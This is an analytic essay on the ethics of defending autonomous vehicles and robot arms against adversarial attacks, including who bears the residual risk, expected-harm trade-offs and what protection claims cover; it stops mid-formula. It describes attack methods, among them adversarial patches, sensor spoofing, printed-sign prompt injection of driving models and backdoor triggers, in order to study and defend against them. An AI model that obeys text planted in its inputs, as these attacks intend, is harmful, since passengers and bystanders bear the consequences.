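# The ethics of defending autonomous vehicles and robots against attack, and who bears the risk when a defence fails

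## How these machines are attacked, how they are defended, and who stands to be hurt

Outsiders can deliberately mislead autonomous vehicles and robots, and the ethics of defending these machines concerns what makers, operators and governments owe the people nearby. An autonomous vehicle drives with no human ready to take over, whereas in many ordinary cars a human drives and software assists. The robots discussed here work near people and include mechanical arms, delivery carts and drones. All of these machines depend on sensors and on neural networks, which are programs that learn from examples how to interpret what the sensors record. Since about 2013, researchers have known that small, calculated changes to an image can make such a network give a badly wrong answer.

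An *adversarial attack* is a deliberate change to what a machine senses, or to the instructions it receives, meant to make it act wrongly. A *defence* is any measure for keeping the machine safe under attack, from special training to an automatic stop. No known defence stops every attack, and the danger that remains despite the defences is called the *residual risk*. This risk falls on particular people, and the first ethical questions are who they are and who decided how much risk they would bear.

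### From the camera to the brakes

In a hypothetical attack, a driverless taxi carrying one passenger approaches a junction with a stop sign. Someone has stuck an *adversarial patch* on the sign. The patch is a printed pattern that makes a vision system miss or misread an object. A human driver would still see a stop sign with an odd sticker on it.

The taxi's camera takes many pictures a second. A neural network called a detector finds objects in each picture and gives each one a label and a confidence score. The attacker has computed the patch so that the score for "stop sign" falls below the level at which the detector reports an object. Other software links detections from one picture to the next and predicts where other road users will go. A planner uses the resulting list of objects, the traffic rules and the taxi's position to compute a path and a speed, and a controller turns these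 into commands for the steering and the brakes. Because the stop sign is missing from the list, the brakes receive no command to stop for it, even though they work properly.

Even in that bad case, other parts of the vehicle may still catch the error. *Testing autonomous vehicles and AI* (Fernández Llorca, Hamon and colleagues, 2024) describes a digital map that holds fixed features such as traffic signs, so a taxi with an up-to-date map has a second record of the sign. Ismail (2026) notes in *Research Shows How Self-Driving AI Can Be Hijacked* that a car that misses the sign will still sense crossing traffic and brake for it.

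Lopez Pellicer, Angelov and Suri (2025) survey 237 papers in *Securing (vision-based) autonomous systems* and stress the opposite danger, that an error at the camera can grow before it reaches the wheels, because planning and control use the output of perception with little human oversight. The danger depends heavily on the system's design. The industry has been moving towards single models that turn camera images directly into a path, which leaves fewer places between camera and brakes for a separate check.

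### Ways to attack

Attackers can stick patches on signs, but plainer patterns can also do harm. Black and white stripes can make a vehicle or robot misjudge how far away an obstacle is, according to the University of Florida's *Simple visual patterns can trick AI-powered vehicles and robots, UF research finds* (2026). In simulations for *Beyond Crash* (2026), an attacker's car drove ahead of a self-driving car and displayed a series of patches that led it to a destination the attacker chose. This worked on 34 of 39 routes, and the method keeps both cars within the traffic rules. A passenger could be abducted this way without a crash.

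Instead of altering the scene, an attacker can feed the sensors a false signal, such as a counterfeit satellite-positioning broadcast, light aimed at a lidar (a sensor that measures distance with laser pulses) or electromagnetic interference that distorts the camera's picture. Lopez Pellicer and colleagues consider the industry's defences against the older attacks on positioning, lidar and radar relatively mature, and see the reliance on cameras as the newer weakness. Some sensor attacks work only in conditions that are rare on real streets. *SoK* (2025), a survey covering cars, ground robots and drones, identifies where they are impractical.

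Machines that process written language can also be attacked with text. In an attack called CHAI, researchers at the University of California, Santa Cruz, put a sign with misleading words in a camera's view, and the model treated the words as an instruction. The attack succeeded 81.8% of the time against DriveLM, a driving model, according to The Decoder's *A printed sign can hijack a self-driving car*. When the sign read "Turn left", DriveLM chose to turn across a crossing with people on it. The team tested the attack in simulations and on a miniature car, and Ismail adds that vehicles now in service may not be vulnerable to it.

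Teymoorianfard, Petit and colleagues (2026), in *ReasonBreak*, attacked Alpamayo, a family of driving models from the chipmaker NVIDIA, by scrambling the words, letters and capitals of harmless text instructions. In simulation, the older of the two models tested strayed markedly from its path in 72% of runs and the newer one in 48%. But both largely ignored malicious instructions that were spelled normally.

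Other attackers target the software itself. They can inject messages into a car's internal network, or tamper with a model's training data so that the model performs normally until a chosen trigger comes into view. Fernández Llorca and colleagues found no known incident of tampered training data in vehicles. They also report that ordinary software weaknesses unrelated to AI seem more common in practice than attacks on perception.

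The least technical attackers exploit the machine's safety behaviour. A driverless taxi stops when a person stands close to it. In San Francisco, a man used this to trap three passengers for about six minutes while he punched the windows, as Griffith recounts in *Trapped! Inside a self-driving car during an anti-robot attack*.

### What the attacker knows, and what counts as success

How well a defence works depends on the attacker. A *threat model* states which attackers the defence must withstand, including what they know and what they can do. Whoever put the patch on the stop sign can print and can reach the sign, but probably has no copy of the taxi's software. Such a person computes the patch on a publicly available model and hopes it also fools the taxi's model, which researchers call a black-box transfer attack. A white-box attacker, who has a full copy of the model, can do much better.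 Fernández Llorca and colleagues expect most attackers of vehicles to be black-box attackers, because makers keep their models secret. They still want independent auditors to have full access, so that the auditors can examine the worst case.

An attacker's knowledge of the defence matters as much as their knowledge of the model. In an *adaptive attack*, the attacker designs the attack around the defence. If the taxi blurs every picture before analysing it, an adaptive attacker looks for a patch that still works after blurring. If a defence has been tested only against attackers who didn't know about it, the test was an easy one.

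Researchers usually report results as an *attack success rate*, the share of attempts, or of video frames, in which the attack has its intended effect. The rate means little unless the reader knows what that effect was. *ReasonBreak* counted any deviation from the path beyond a set threshold, whether or not a collision followed. *Off the Rails* (2026) reports a 100% success rate for a random pattern against one driving model, but dismisses it as spurious because collisions did not become more frequent. *Experimental Evaluation of Security Attacks on Self-Driving Car Platforms* (2026) argues for testing whole vehicles, citing a finding that attacks that cause over 70% misdetection can leave a complete driving system unaffected.

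An attack's success rate should also be reported with the machine's *clean performance* as a baseline, which is how well the machine does when nobody is attacking it. A robot that often drops things will also drop them under attack, so only the additional failures should be attributed to the attack.

### Ways to defend

The taxi's maker can act at several points between the camera and the brakes, and can combine measures.

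In *adversarial training*, developers create pictures that contain attacks, such as stop signs with patches on them, label them correctly, and train the detector on them along with ordinary pictures. The finished detector runs as fast as before. But training takes much more computation, the detector is still poorly protected against attacks that the developers did not include, and it can perform somewhat worse on ordinary pictures.

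Cleaning the input means altering each picture before the detector receives it, by shrinking, cropping or blurring it, or by having a second model redraw it without the disturbance. The simple versions are fast and need little computing power, but Lopez Pellicer and colleagues note that adaptive attackers and physical patches often get past them. Text can be cleaned in a similar way. Teymoorianfard and colleagues put instructions into lower case, removed stray symbols and matched each word against a short vocabulary. The share of cases in which they could change the older model's stated reasoning fell from 84% to 43%, though they point out that this method does not address adaptive attacks.

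One defence is to check several models or sensors against one another. A patch that defeats one camera model may not defeat a second, and printing on a metal sign barely changes its radar echo. But radar cannot tell a stop sign from any other plate, so the taxi still needs its map or another camera model to know what the sign means. Extra models and sensors require more hardware and add delay. Tesla deliberately leaves out lidar and radar, so its vehicles cannot check a camera against either.

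Attack detection looks for signs of tampering, such as an unusually disordered area of the picture or an object whose apparent movement is physically impossible. It struggles with attacks that resemble ordinary scenery. An alarm helps only if the machine can then do something safe. The common default is a *safe stop*, in which the machine halts when it detects danger or cannot continue safely. The man in San Francisco exploited this readiness to halt.

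*Certified robustness* means proving mathematically, rather than testing, that no change to the input within a stated limit can change a model's output. PatchCleanser, a method for image recognition, covers parts of a picture with masks. If the model gives the right answer under every pair of masks in a suitable set, then no patch small enough to fit beneath one mask can change the result, wherever the attacker places it. The survey gives the limit as 2% of the picture's area, and the tests used general photo collections rather than road scenes specifically. Lopez Pellicer and colleagues rank certified defences among the most promising against physical attacks, but acknowledge that they slow the machine down and cover only attacks within the limit.

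Software updates come last, after someone finds a weakness. A maker can repair vehicles already on the road or recall them, as Amazon's robotaxi company Zoox did in July 2026 with more than a hundred vehicles that failed to identify smoke, according to Engadget's *Robotaxis aren't always a smooth ride*. No attacker was involved in that case. Every vehicle with the same software has the same weakness until it is repaired, so Fernández Llorca and colleagues have good reason to prefer fixes in the original design.

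It is less clear how these measures perform outside the laboratory. *Revisiting Adversarial Perception Attacks and Defense Methods on Autonomous Driving Systems* (2025) compares several of them, including adversarial training and image cleaning, on OpenPilot, a commercially available driver-assistance system. It reports both strengths and limitations.

### What tests on real machines have found

Most studies of sign attacks use models from academic research. *Revisiting Physical-World Adversarial Attack on Traffic Sign Recognition* (Wang, Xie and colleagues, 2024) reports the first large measurement on cars sold to the public. The team borrowed or rented four cars from 2023 and 2024, all from the fifteen best-selling brands in the United States and all able to display traffic signs to the driver. They printed stickers from three published attacks, computing each on two public detection models,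 for a stop sign and a 25 mph limit sign. Only one of the cars recognises both signs, so this gave 30 combinations of car, sign and sticker. The team tested each combination three times, at 5 mph, on an empty rooftop car park. An attack succeeded if the car failed to display the sign when the driver needed it.

Twenty-eight of the 30 combinations had no effect. The other two worked every time, both against the stop-sign function of the same car. The overall success rate was 6.67%, compared with an average of 51.6% in the original papers for attacks on unfamiliar models. The published rates were also a poor guide to which attacks would work. The attack with the highest published rate, 89.8%, failed on every car, while one with a published rate of 18.9% was one of the two that worked.

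Part of the explanation may be that the cars remember signs they have detected. The researchers showed each car a sign for one to three seconds, hid it, waited for up to a minute and then drove past the spot. Three of the four cars still had the sign in memory. This makes a real sign harder to hide and a fake one easier to plant. Suppose that a patch hides a sign from the detector at any given moment with probability *p*, and that the system could register the sign at *n* independent moments. The patch has to work at all of them, so the sign stays hidden with probability *p*ⁿ, or about 35% for *p* = 0.9 and *n* = 10. A fake sign needs to register only once. If it does so at any given moment with probability *q*, its overall chance is 1 − (1 − *q*)ⁿ, or about 65% over the same ten moments even when *q* is as low as 0.1. When Wang and colleagues recalculated earlier results on this principle,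 the apparent success rates of some attacks fell from between roughly 50% and 90% to 6.6% or less, even for attackers with full knowledge of the model.

Memory cannot fully explain which cars resisted the attacks, though. The one car that kept no record of a hidden sign resisted every attack, and the one car that failed does store stop signs.

This is only partly reassuring for the taxi. The tests used driver-assistance cars moving at little more than walking pace, and included no driverless taxis. The researchers estimate that their results hold for at least a third of the sign-recognition systems sold in the United States in 2023, but that figure counts every sale by five brands, even though only one model was tested from each of four of them. An average across different cars is also a poor guide to the risk for a taxi company's customers. The company's taxis all run the same software,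 so a sticker that reliably defeats one is likely to defeat the rest.

A robot arm fared worse in *Partially Observable Adversarial Patch Attacks on Vision-Language-Action Models in Robotics* (Wang, Han and colleagues, 2026). The arm was controlled by a vision-language-action model, which turns camera pictures and a written instruction into movements. The researchers placed a printed patch, 18 centimetres square, in view of the overhead camera and ran each of two tasks 50 times with the patch and 50 times without. With the patch, the arm's success rate fell from 72% to 12% at putting a bottle into a pot, and from 58% to 8% at moving a toy tiger from one bowl to another. In simulations, compressing the picture reduced the attack's success rate only from 81.0% to 79.2%, and blurring it reduced the rate only to 80.2%.

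Their threat model is fairly demanding, because the attacker needs to see the start of a run and have some inside information about the model. The attacker cannot change the model or command the arm. Their attack success rate counts every failed run as a success for the attacker, which gives the patch 88% and 92% on the two physical tasks. But the arm fails 28% and 42% of the time without the patch. The drop in how often the arm completes each task is a fairer measure, and it is still large at 60 and 50 percentage points.

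Yang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Exploiting Vulnerabilities*, designed a patterned ball, 3 centimetres in radius, using only the outputs of the models they attacked. On a real two-armed robot, the ball cut average success over five tasks from 60.2% to 28.4% with one model and from 43.2% to 17.6% with another. In simulation, the attack's effect roughly halved when only one of the robot's three cameras had the ball in view, which gives some support to using several viewpoints as a defence. Both teams studying robots counted failed tasks but did not measure the danger to a person standing beside the arm.

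There appears to be no public record of a road injury caused by an attack on a vehicle's perception. Fernández Llorca and colleagues grade threats in four steps, from a weakness in a model doing an unrelated task to one that affects a vehicle on the road. Almost all the deliberate attacks they list stop at the second step, a demonstration on a relevant model, and a few reach the third, a trial on a test vehicle. They write that people generally assume real incidents involving vision systems have an innocent cause.

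This is less reassuring than it sounds, because crash investigators often need the maker's help to obtain and interpret a vehicle's data, forensic work on this kind of attack is difficult, and anyone can peel off a sticker before the police arrive. Still, the attacks with known victims so far are of the kind Griffith describes, which don't require a patch.

### Who chooses the defence, and who is exposed

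Ten parties have a stake in whether the taxi stops. One company may fill several of the roles at once.

| Party | Role | Influence on the defence | What a failure can bring |
|---|---|---|---|
| Passenger | Rides in the vehicle; with a robot, the user who gives it a task | Can refuse to ride or use it | Injury, confinement |
| Bystander | Is near the machine but neither uses it nor profits from it | None | Injury |
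| Owner | Holds the machine as property | Chooses what to buy and how to maintain it | Damage, claims |
| Operator | Runs the service from day to day | Sets routes, conditions of use and rules for emergencies | Claims, suspension of the service |
| Remote helper | Assists vehicles from a distance | Acts case by case within the operator's rules | Blame for a decision made with little information |
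| Maker | Designs and sells the machine | Chooses sensors, training, checks and the default stop | Claims, recalls |
| Component supplier | Sells the maker a part, such as a camera or a detector | Decides how far to harden that part | Claims, lost contracts |
| Insurer | Pays for losses in return for a premium | Can set conditions and prices | Payouts |
| State | Admits machines to public space and investigates accidents | Sets minimum requirements | Public costs, loss of trust |
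| Attacker | Misleads the machine on purpose | Looks for the gap that the others left | Punishment, if identified |

Most decisions about the taxi's defence are made long before it reaches the junction. Adversarial training and formal proof have to happen during development or before deployment, and Fernández Llorca and colleagues assign both to the model's provider. A state could require a minimum level of defence, but it would have to specify which attacks that covers, and according to the same paper there is no scientific consensus on how to define the alterations that an autonomous car should withstand. So for now, makers and their suppliers have wide discretion over the threat model.

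The operator decides what happens once something has gone wrong. When the passengers in San Francisco rang for help, support staff at Waymo, which ran the taxi, said they would not direct the car away while someone stood next to it, and the car's software gave the riders no way to drive it themselves. Those passengers had at least chosen to take the taxi, unlike the driver coming through the junction from the side or the children whom a 25 mph limit often exists to protect. Pedestrians cannot tell which defences an approaching taxi has, let alone choose better ones.

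## The price of a defence when nobody is attacking

When a maker hardens the taxi's detector against patched stop signs, it also changes how the detector handles ordinary streets. Most journeys involve no attacker. If the hardened detector reads clean pictures slightly less well, people in and near the taxi bear the loss on those journeys. This fall in clean performance is the *price* of the defence. Defences also take money, computing power and time, but the maker bears most of that burden.

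If a defence lowers a network's accuracy by two percentage points, a program that sorts holiday photographs will mislabel some more pictures. A vehicle or robot moves according to the network's output, so the same loss of accuracy can injure people. If the defence makes a detector miss pedestrians at dusk slightly more often, the vehicle will, over enough journeys, hit somebody whom the undefended detector would have found. That person has no connection with any attack, and investigators are unlikely to trace the injury to the defence.

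### Why resistance can cost accuracy

Networks learn to use any pattern that helps them answer correctly, including patterns too faint for people to notice. *Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy* (Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues, 2018) shows the consequence in a small mathematical example where every item belongs to one of two classes. One strong feature matches the correct class 95% of the time. Many other features each lean very slightly towards the correct class, and their average is right more than 99% of the time, so ordinary training relies on that average. An attacker who can shift every feature a little can push all the faint ones towards the wrong class, which reduces accuracy to below 1%. A classifier that uses only the strong feature is 95% accurate with or without the attacker, but when nobody is attacking, it is at least four points less accurate than the ordinary classifier.

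In this example, no training method can avoid a trade-off between accuracy on clean items and accuracy on attacked ones. A classifier that gets a share δ of clean items wrong can get at most a share 19δ of attacked items right. One with 99% accuracy on clean items can therefore reach at most 19% under attack, and one with 96% can reach at most 76%.

Yang, Rashtchian and colleagues (2020), in *A Closer Look at Accuracy vs. Robustness*, doubt that real images force a trade-off between the two. In four standard image collections, they measured how far each image lies from the nearest image with a different label. Excluding a few duplicates and very noisy images, the distance was at least three times the change that such experiments usually allow an attacker. They also proved that a perfectly accurate and robust classifier exists whenever the classes are far enough apart, and they blame current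 training methods for the trade-off. But their proof does not show how to train that classifier. Their distance measure also applies to faint changes spread over a whole image, whereas a patch can change a small area as much as the attacker likes.

Later results suggest that much of the accuracy lost on unattacked images is due to the training method. *Anchored Rank-Adversarial Fine-Tuning of Pretrained Visual Place Recognition Models* (2026) compares two ways of hardening models that recognise a location from a picture. After three rounds of training, the two models had lost 9.5 and 6.9 points of accuracy on unattacked images with plain adversarial training, and 2.2 and 1.4 points with the newer method. Plain adversarial training eventually produced somewhat more robust models, but they lost roughly three times as much of this accuracy.

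Buyers often cannot tell how much a defence lowers accuracy, because papers on hardened models seldom report how an undefended model performs. If they learn only that a hardened model is 84% accurate, they cannot know whether the defence lowered its accuracy by two points or ten. In *VanillaBench*, Bunzel (2026) compared 186 hardened image classifiers published between 2018 and 2024 with undefended models of the same or a closely related design. The average loss of accuracy ranged from 3.5 to 17.5 percentage points across four tests.

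A defence can also make a machine more cautious when nobody is attacking. In *Sparse Threats, Focused Defense* (2026), a simulated driving agent trained against attacks still completed every attack-free run, but it drove more cautiously than an undefended agent. *CertVLA* (2026) describes a check for robot arms that lets the developer cap the share of attack-free runs it rejects. In the main experiments the cap was half, and the arm carried on without a certificate after a rejection. If a maker linked the same check to a safe stop, up to half of ordinary runs could end in a halt. That might be tolerable for an arm in a cage, but not for a taxi in a live traffic lane.

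### The first tests on robots

For *Adversarial Training is Not Ready for Robot Learning* (2021), Lechner, Hasani and colleagues built a wheeled robot that follows a person from about a metre away. One network reads the hand gestures that switch following on and off, and another turns laser scans into commands for the wheels. The researchers trained the second network so that they could prove it would never drive the robot forward when the scan showed an obstacle within 20 centimetres. They wrote three increasingly strict versions of this rule and ran the robot through seven scenarios, including a narrow hallway and a route around boxes.

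The robot completed all seven without the rule, but five, then four, then none as the rule became stricter. Yet the undefended network was dangerous, because a crafted laser reading could make it drive the robot forward with a large object 10 centimetres ahead.

The gesture network showed a similar pattern. It made two mistakes that switched the robot's mode after ordinary training, and two after mild adversarial training. After somewhat stronger adversarial training it made 18, including four in a scenario where the robot only had to stay idle. A robot that starts moving when nobody has asked it to is much more likely to injure someone than a mislabelled photograph is.

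A year later, Lechner, Amini and colleagues (2022), in *Revisiting the Adversarial Robustness-Accuracy Tradeoff in Robot Learning*, tested whether five newer techniques, such as larger networks and refined forms of adversarial training, had removed the problem. They trained 456 models for three tasks:

- **Driving.** Networks steered a simulated car from camera pictures. Most networks with ordinary training completed all 200 summer and winter runs without leaving the road. None of those trained against the stronger attacks drove safely, and adversarial training did further damage in autumn scenes, which were absent from the training data.
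- **Navigation.** This was the laser-guided robot again. Earlier trials had suggested that it needed at least 80% accuracy to perform acceptably, and no network with a proven safety rule reached that level.
- **Gestures.** The most accurate network on new pictures, at 94.1%, was one with ordinary training.

The team concluded that the loss of clean accuracy outweighed the gain by an order of magnitude, but the paper is inconsistent about what the gain is. Its abstract compares the loss with the robustness from adversarial training, while its list of contributions compares it with the much smaller improvements from the newer techniques.

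The gesture results support only the comparison with the newer techniques. In one standard network, training against moderate attacks cut clean accuracy from 93.5% to 68.6% but raised accuracy under attack from 2.3% to 77.0%, a gain three times the size of the loss. The largest network, with the most refined training, did slightly better on clean pictures than its undefended version, at 88.9% against 85.9%. So in 2022 the effect on clean accuracy already varied greatly with network size and training method, although the undefended models were still the safer choice for driving on a normal day.

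### A smaller price on a robot arm

*Robustness as a Transferable Skill* (Zhang, Yang and colleagues, November 2026) found a far smaller loss of performance from defences when nobody is attacking. The researchers worked mainly with OpenVLA-OFT, a vision-language-action model that receives pictures from a fixed camera and a camera on the arm's wrist. They tested it in simulation on groups of ten tasks, running each task 50 times, for 500 runs per condition. The attack puts a patch in the view of both cameras.

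The adversarial training in this study, a method from *Model-agnostic Adversarial Attack and Defense for Vision-Language-Action Models* (2025), changes only the part of the model that processes pictures. Half of the training objective trains the model to process patched pictures as it used to process clean ones, and the other half trains it to leave its processing of clean pictures unchanged. The second half is probably much of the reason the defence reduces performance so little when nobody is attacking.

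On the group of long, multi-stage tasks, adversarial training lowered the success rate without an attack from 93.2% to 92.6%. Under the two-camera attack, it raised the success rate from 10.0% to 85.2%, but the patch used in that attack was designed to fool the undefended model. When the researchers redesigned the patch against the defended model, using the same amount of computation, the success rate was 43.8%.

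Protection fell even further when the kind of attack changed. With an older model, OpenVLA, on a different group of tasks, adversarial training raised success from zero to 60.4% under the attack used in training, but success was 2.8% under an attack that diverts the model's attention. Another training method, SARF, reached 74.6% and 73.0% against the same two attacks, while success without an attack barely changed, from 79.2% to 79.0%. Broad protection may therefore be possible with little loss of performance when nobody is attacking. However, SARF and the attention attack come from the same earlier paper, so SARF's designers knew in advance that it would be tested against that attack.

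Across three models and two groups of tasks, adversarial training lowered the success rate in the absence of an attack by 0.6 to 2.8 percentage points. The researchers also tried copying the changes learned on some tasks into a model built for others, which saves makers from retraining. On one model, this lowered success on the long tasks without an attack from 81.0% to 75.8%, compared with 78.6% after full adversarial training.

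Zhang and colleagues then tested a physical arm on four tasks, with 100 trials for each task and condition. Printed patches cut average success from 68.0% to 20.3%, and adversarial training brought it back up to 48.5%. They don't report how often the adversarially trained arm succeeded without patches, so any loss of performance from the defence when nobody is attacking remains unmeasured on a real machine.

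Some safeguards don't change the model itself. The defence in Wang, Li and Xu's *Defending Vision-Language-Action Models against Transferable Attacks via Visual-Proprioceptive Consistency* (2026) compares where the model appears to locate the arm in the picture with where the arm's joint sensors place it, and masks the suspicious part of the picture if the two disagree. When there was no attack, the success rate changed by no more than three points in either direction. In Zhang, Yue and colleagues' *GUARDAD* (2026), a layer of traffic logic checks a driving model's chosen action and prompts the model again if the action looks unsafe. This cut the accident rate by 32.07 points and raised the score for driving tasks by 6.85. The scenes were accident-prone but contained no attacker trying to get around the logic.

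### How often attackers must strike

Whether a price is worth paying depends on how common attacks are. Suppose that attackers interfere with a share *q* of all runs. Without a defence, the machine fails in a share *f* of clean runs and a share *a* of attacked runs. The defence adds Δc to the failure rate without attack and takes Δa off the failure rate under attack. An attacked failure is *s* times as bad as an ordinary one. With one ordinary failure as the unit, the expected harm per run is:

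- without the defence: (1 − *q*)*f* + *qsa*
- with the defence: (1 − *q*)(*f* + Δc) + *qs*(*a* − Δa)

The defence reduces harm when *qs*Δa is greater than (1 − *q*)Δc. Setting the two equal gives the break-even attack rate:

*q*\* = Δc / (Δc + *s*Δa)

For the long tasks with the redesigned patch, Δc is 0.6 points and Δa is 33.8. If an attacked failure is no worse than an ordinary one, the defence does more good than harm once attackers interfere with about 1.7% of runs. If an attacked failure is ten times worse, that threshold falls to about 0.2%. The same calculation for other results shows that the threshold depends heavily on the attack.

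| Test | Δc (points) | Δa (points) | *q*\* at *s* = 1 | *q*\* at *s* = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gesture network, moderate adversarial training (Lechner and colleagues) | 24.9 | 74.7 | 25% | 3.2% |
| Arm, long tasks, fixed patch (Zhang and colleagues) | 0.6 | 75.2 | 0.8% | 0.08% |
| Arm, long tasks, redesigned patch | 0.6 | 33.8 | 1.7% | 0.2% |
| Older arm model, attack used in training | 2.0 | 60.4 | 3.2% | 0.3% |
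| Older arm model, attention attack | 2.0 | 2.8 | 42% | 6.7% |

Even the low attack rates may be too high for a road. Nobody has published a rate of attacks on vehicle perception, but if attackers interfered with one run in a million and the robot arm's figures for the redesigned patch held for a taxi, a failure under attack would have to be nearly 18,000 times as bad as an ordinary one to justify the defence. At rates this low, whether the defence is justified depends almost entirely on whether it really causes extra failures when nobody is attacking.

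The arm study is too small to settle that. A difference of 0.6 points is three runs in 500, or 463 successes instead of 466. If the runs are independent, the 95% confidence interval extends from a gain of about 2.6 points to a loss of about 3.8. A loss of 3.8 points would raise the break-even attack rate from 1.7% to about 10%. If the true effect is zero or a gain, the defence is worth having however rare attacks are. Distinguishing a loss of 0.6 points from no loss would take around 14,000 runs per condition.

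All six comparisons in the study show some loss, which makes it more likely that the defence really does reduce performance when nobody is attacking. But in *Model-agnostic Adversarial Attack and Defense for Vision-Language-Action Models*, the same training method raised failures without an attack by about one and a half percentage points on average over four groups of tasks, while lowering them from 26.9% to 22.8% on one group. Zhang and colleagues report a loss of two percentage points for the same model on that group.

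These numbers also count failed tasks rather than injuries to people near the machine. An arm that stops short of a bottle may fail harmlessly, while one that reaches it may have swung past somebody's face on the way. The factor *s* is meant to capture the difference in harm, but it can't be estimated from these experiments because they did not record contact with a person. The formula also treats the extra clean failures as no worse than the old ones. In the 2021 study, the laser-guided robot's new failures under the two milder rules all happened while it was driving forward. If new failures are more dangerous than old ones, Δc needs its own weight.

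### The argument from expected harm

The break-even formula is an application of the more general rule that a maker should choose the defence that minimises expected harm. The argument for this rule has four premises.

1. A maker choosing a defence should aim to limit harm to people, and an injury counts the same whoever suffers it and whether an attack or an ordinary error caused it.
2. For every option, including no defence, the maker can estimate how likely each harm is with and without an attack, and how often attacks will happen.
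3. The right way to compare uncertain harms is to multiply each one by its probability and add up the results.
4. No other duty rules out the option with the lowest total.

It follows that the maker should choose the option with the lowest total.

The first premise is attractive because a broken leg is just as bad for a pedestrian when no attacker caused it. The premise also corrects a likely bias. Attacks make headlines, whereas a slightly higher rate of ordinary errors is hard to notice, so a company that cares about its reputation may protect too heavily against attacks. The law of large numbers supports the third premise, since over millions of independent journeys the actual injury rate will be close to the expected one.

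### Attackers respond to defences

One objection is that attackers, unlike the weather, choose their targets, and they attack weak machines more often than strong ones. A maker who leaves a machine undefended because attacks are rare may therefore make them common, which would make the estimate in the second premise wrong.

The defender of the rule can reply that each option should have its own attack rate. On the long tasks, the undefended arm fails in 6.8% of clean runs and 90.0% of attacked ones. The hardened arm fails in 7.4% of clean runs, and in 56.2% of attacked ones when the attacker redesigns the patch. Suppose that all failures are equally bad and that attackers would interfere with 0.5% of runs on either arm. The undefended arm then fails less often overall, in about 7.2% of runs against 7.6%. But if attackers learn that it is an easy target and interfere with 3% of its runs, its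 overall failure rate rises to 9.3%, while the hardened arm's stays at 7.6%. The hardened arm becomes the better choice once the undefended arm's attack rate exceeds about 1%.

This reply preserves the rule but makes it much harder to apply, because the maker has to predict how attackers will behave, including whether they will move on to somebody else's machine. Attackers also choose their method. If they can easily switch to the attention attack, the relevant break-even rate for the older arm model is 42% rather than 3.2%.

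Planning for constant attack would avoid these predictions, but it would favour almost any gain in robustness, however much it worsened performance without an attack. It could lead a maker to choose a robot that fails all seven scenarios when nobody is attacking. It is more sensible to work out the total for a range of plausible attack rates and prefer a defence that does reasonably well across the range.

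### One flaw can affect a whole fleet

The large numbers behind the third premise help only if failures are independent, and machines that run the same software share its weaknesses. In a fleet of 1,000 taxis, each with a one-in-a-thousand chance of a successful attack on any given day, one taxi fails per day on average, whether or not the failures are independent. If they are independent, more than five taxis fail on fewer than one day in a thousand. If a single flaw exposes all the taxis together, none fail on 999 days out of a thousand, on average, and all 1,000 fail on the remaining day.

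Robot-arm models adapted from the same public model can share a flaw. Wang, Li and Xu computed seven patches on one group of simulated tasks and tried them on models that developers had adapted from the same public model for three other groups. Every patch cut the success rate from between 53% and 73% to 10% or less. The attacker needed neither the adapted models nor their training data. Two of the three patches tried on another model family, π0, did much less damage. These were simulations, and a physical patch still has to be in front of each machine. A copied design or a remote attack on software could reach many machines at once much more easily.

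Someone who accepts the expected-harm rule can answer that a mass failure often causes more harm per victim, and that the total should include that extra harm. Ambulances arrive late when hundreds of people need them, blocked roads delay people who were nowhere near a taxi, and engineers have no time to repair the other vehicles after the first crash. Once the maker counts these effects, the mass failure has the higher expected harm, and under the rule the maker should do more to prevent it.

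Some people would avoid the mass failure even if it caused no extra injuries. That preference conflicts with the third premise and needs its own justification, because an injury is just as bad for the victim on a day when nobody else is hurt. The strongest reason for extra caution is probably that the estimate is uncertain. A maker can check its rate of ordinary errors against millions of journeys, but it has no such record for a fleet-wide attack that has never happened. A mistake in that estimate would affect every vehicle at once.

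### Different people gain and lose

The total also doesn't show who is hurt. Suppose a fleet of robots makes a million runs a year, attackers interfere with 2% of them, and the arm's figures for the redesigned patch apply. The defence then prevents 6,760 failures in attacked runs and causes 5,880 in clean runs, for a net reduction of 880. But the people present at those 5,880 failures would have been fine without the defence, and most of them will never have been near an attack.

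The usual reply is that nobody knows in advance who the defence will help and who it will harm. If everyone faces the same 2% chance of an attack on each run, the defence lowers everyone's overall risk, so each person has a selfish reason to want it. Those who later suffer a failure it causes are unlucky, but the defence had still improved their odds.

This works only if the risk of attack is spread fairly evenly. The break-even rate applies to each person as well as to the fleet, so at *s* = 1 the defence benefits only people whose own runs face an attack rate above 1.7%. Suppose that attackers interfere with 5% of runs in the city centre and none in a quiet suburb, and that the centre accounts for 40% of all runs. The fleet-wide rate is still 2%, so the defence still benefits the fleet as a whole. But it exposes people in the suburb to its full risk without benefiting them. Whether a better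 total can justify this is a moral question that the formula doesn't settle.

The maker may be able to avoid part of the conflict by running the hardened model in the city centre and the ordinary one in the suburb. That lowers the total further, as long as attackers do not find out where the ordinary model runs.

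## What a claim of protection covers

A taxi maker that installs a defence might tell the public that its detector resisted every attack the engineers tried, that a mathematical proof rules out any change in the detector's output from attacks within a stated limit, or that the taxi is safe. These claims need different evidence. Neither tests nor proofs about the detector are enough to show that the taxi is safe, though a pedestrian who reads "tested" or "certified" may well assume it is.

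### Resisting the attacks somebody tried

A test can show that a defence fails, but no number of failed attacks can prove that none will succeed. Carlini, Athalye and colleagues (2019), in *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness*, call robustness a "negative goal" for this reason. The best evidence a tester can offer is a determined search that found no successful attack. Random testing is a particularly weak search because an attacker looks for failures on purpose. If a system fails once in a billion random runs, a million such runs have less than a 0.1% chance of revealing the failure.

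Many defences have not been tested hard enough. *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research* (2018) counts 18 proposed defences that later work showed to be weaker than their designers had reported. *Revisiting Adversarial Patch Defenses on Object Detectors* (Zheng, Sun and colleagues, 2025) compared 11 defences against patches that hide people from a detector, and found that adaptive attacks could get past many of them. One defence, PAD, held up well but took about 30 seconds per picture. In trials with printed patches, it also tended to mistake people for patches, which made the detector's results wrong.

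A good test result can also be very narrow. In *AD²*, Sahu, Hazra and colleagues (2026) built a system that labels camera pictures as normal or as one of three attacks: blur caused by sound waves, stripes caused by electromagnetic interference, and ghost objects. They trained it on examples of those same three attacks. They acknowledge that someone could design an attack to evade such a system, but suggest that this may take too much computation to be practical against a moving vehicle, which may be right but was not tested. A maker using this system could honestly claim that it recognises three attacks in simulation. The much broader claim that it "detects attacks on the camera" could be badly misleading, as shown by the robot arm that resisted one patch attack and then failed almost completely against another.

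### Proving resistance within a limit

A certificate replaces the search with a proof. Let *f* be a classifier, *x* a picture and δ the attacker's change to it. The classifier is certified at *x* within a radius *R* if

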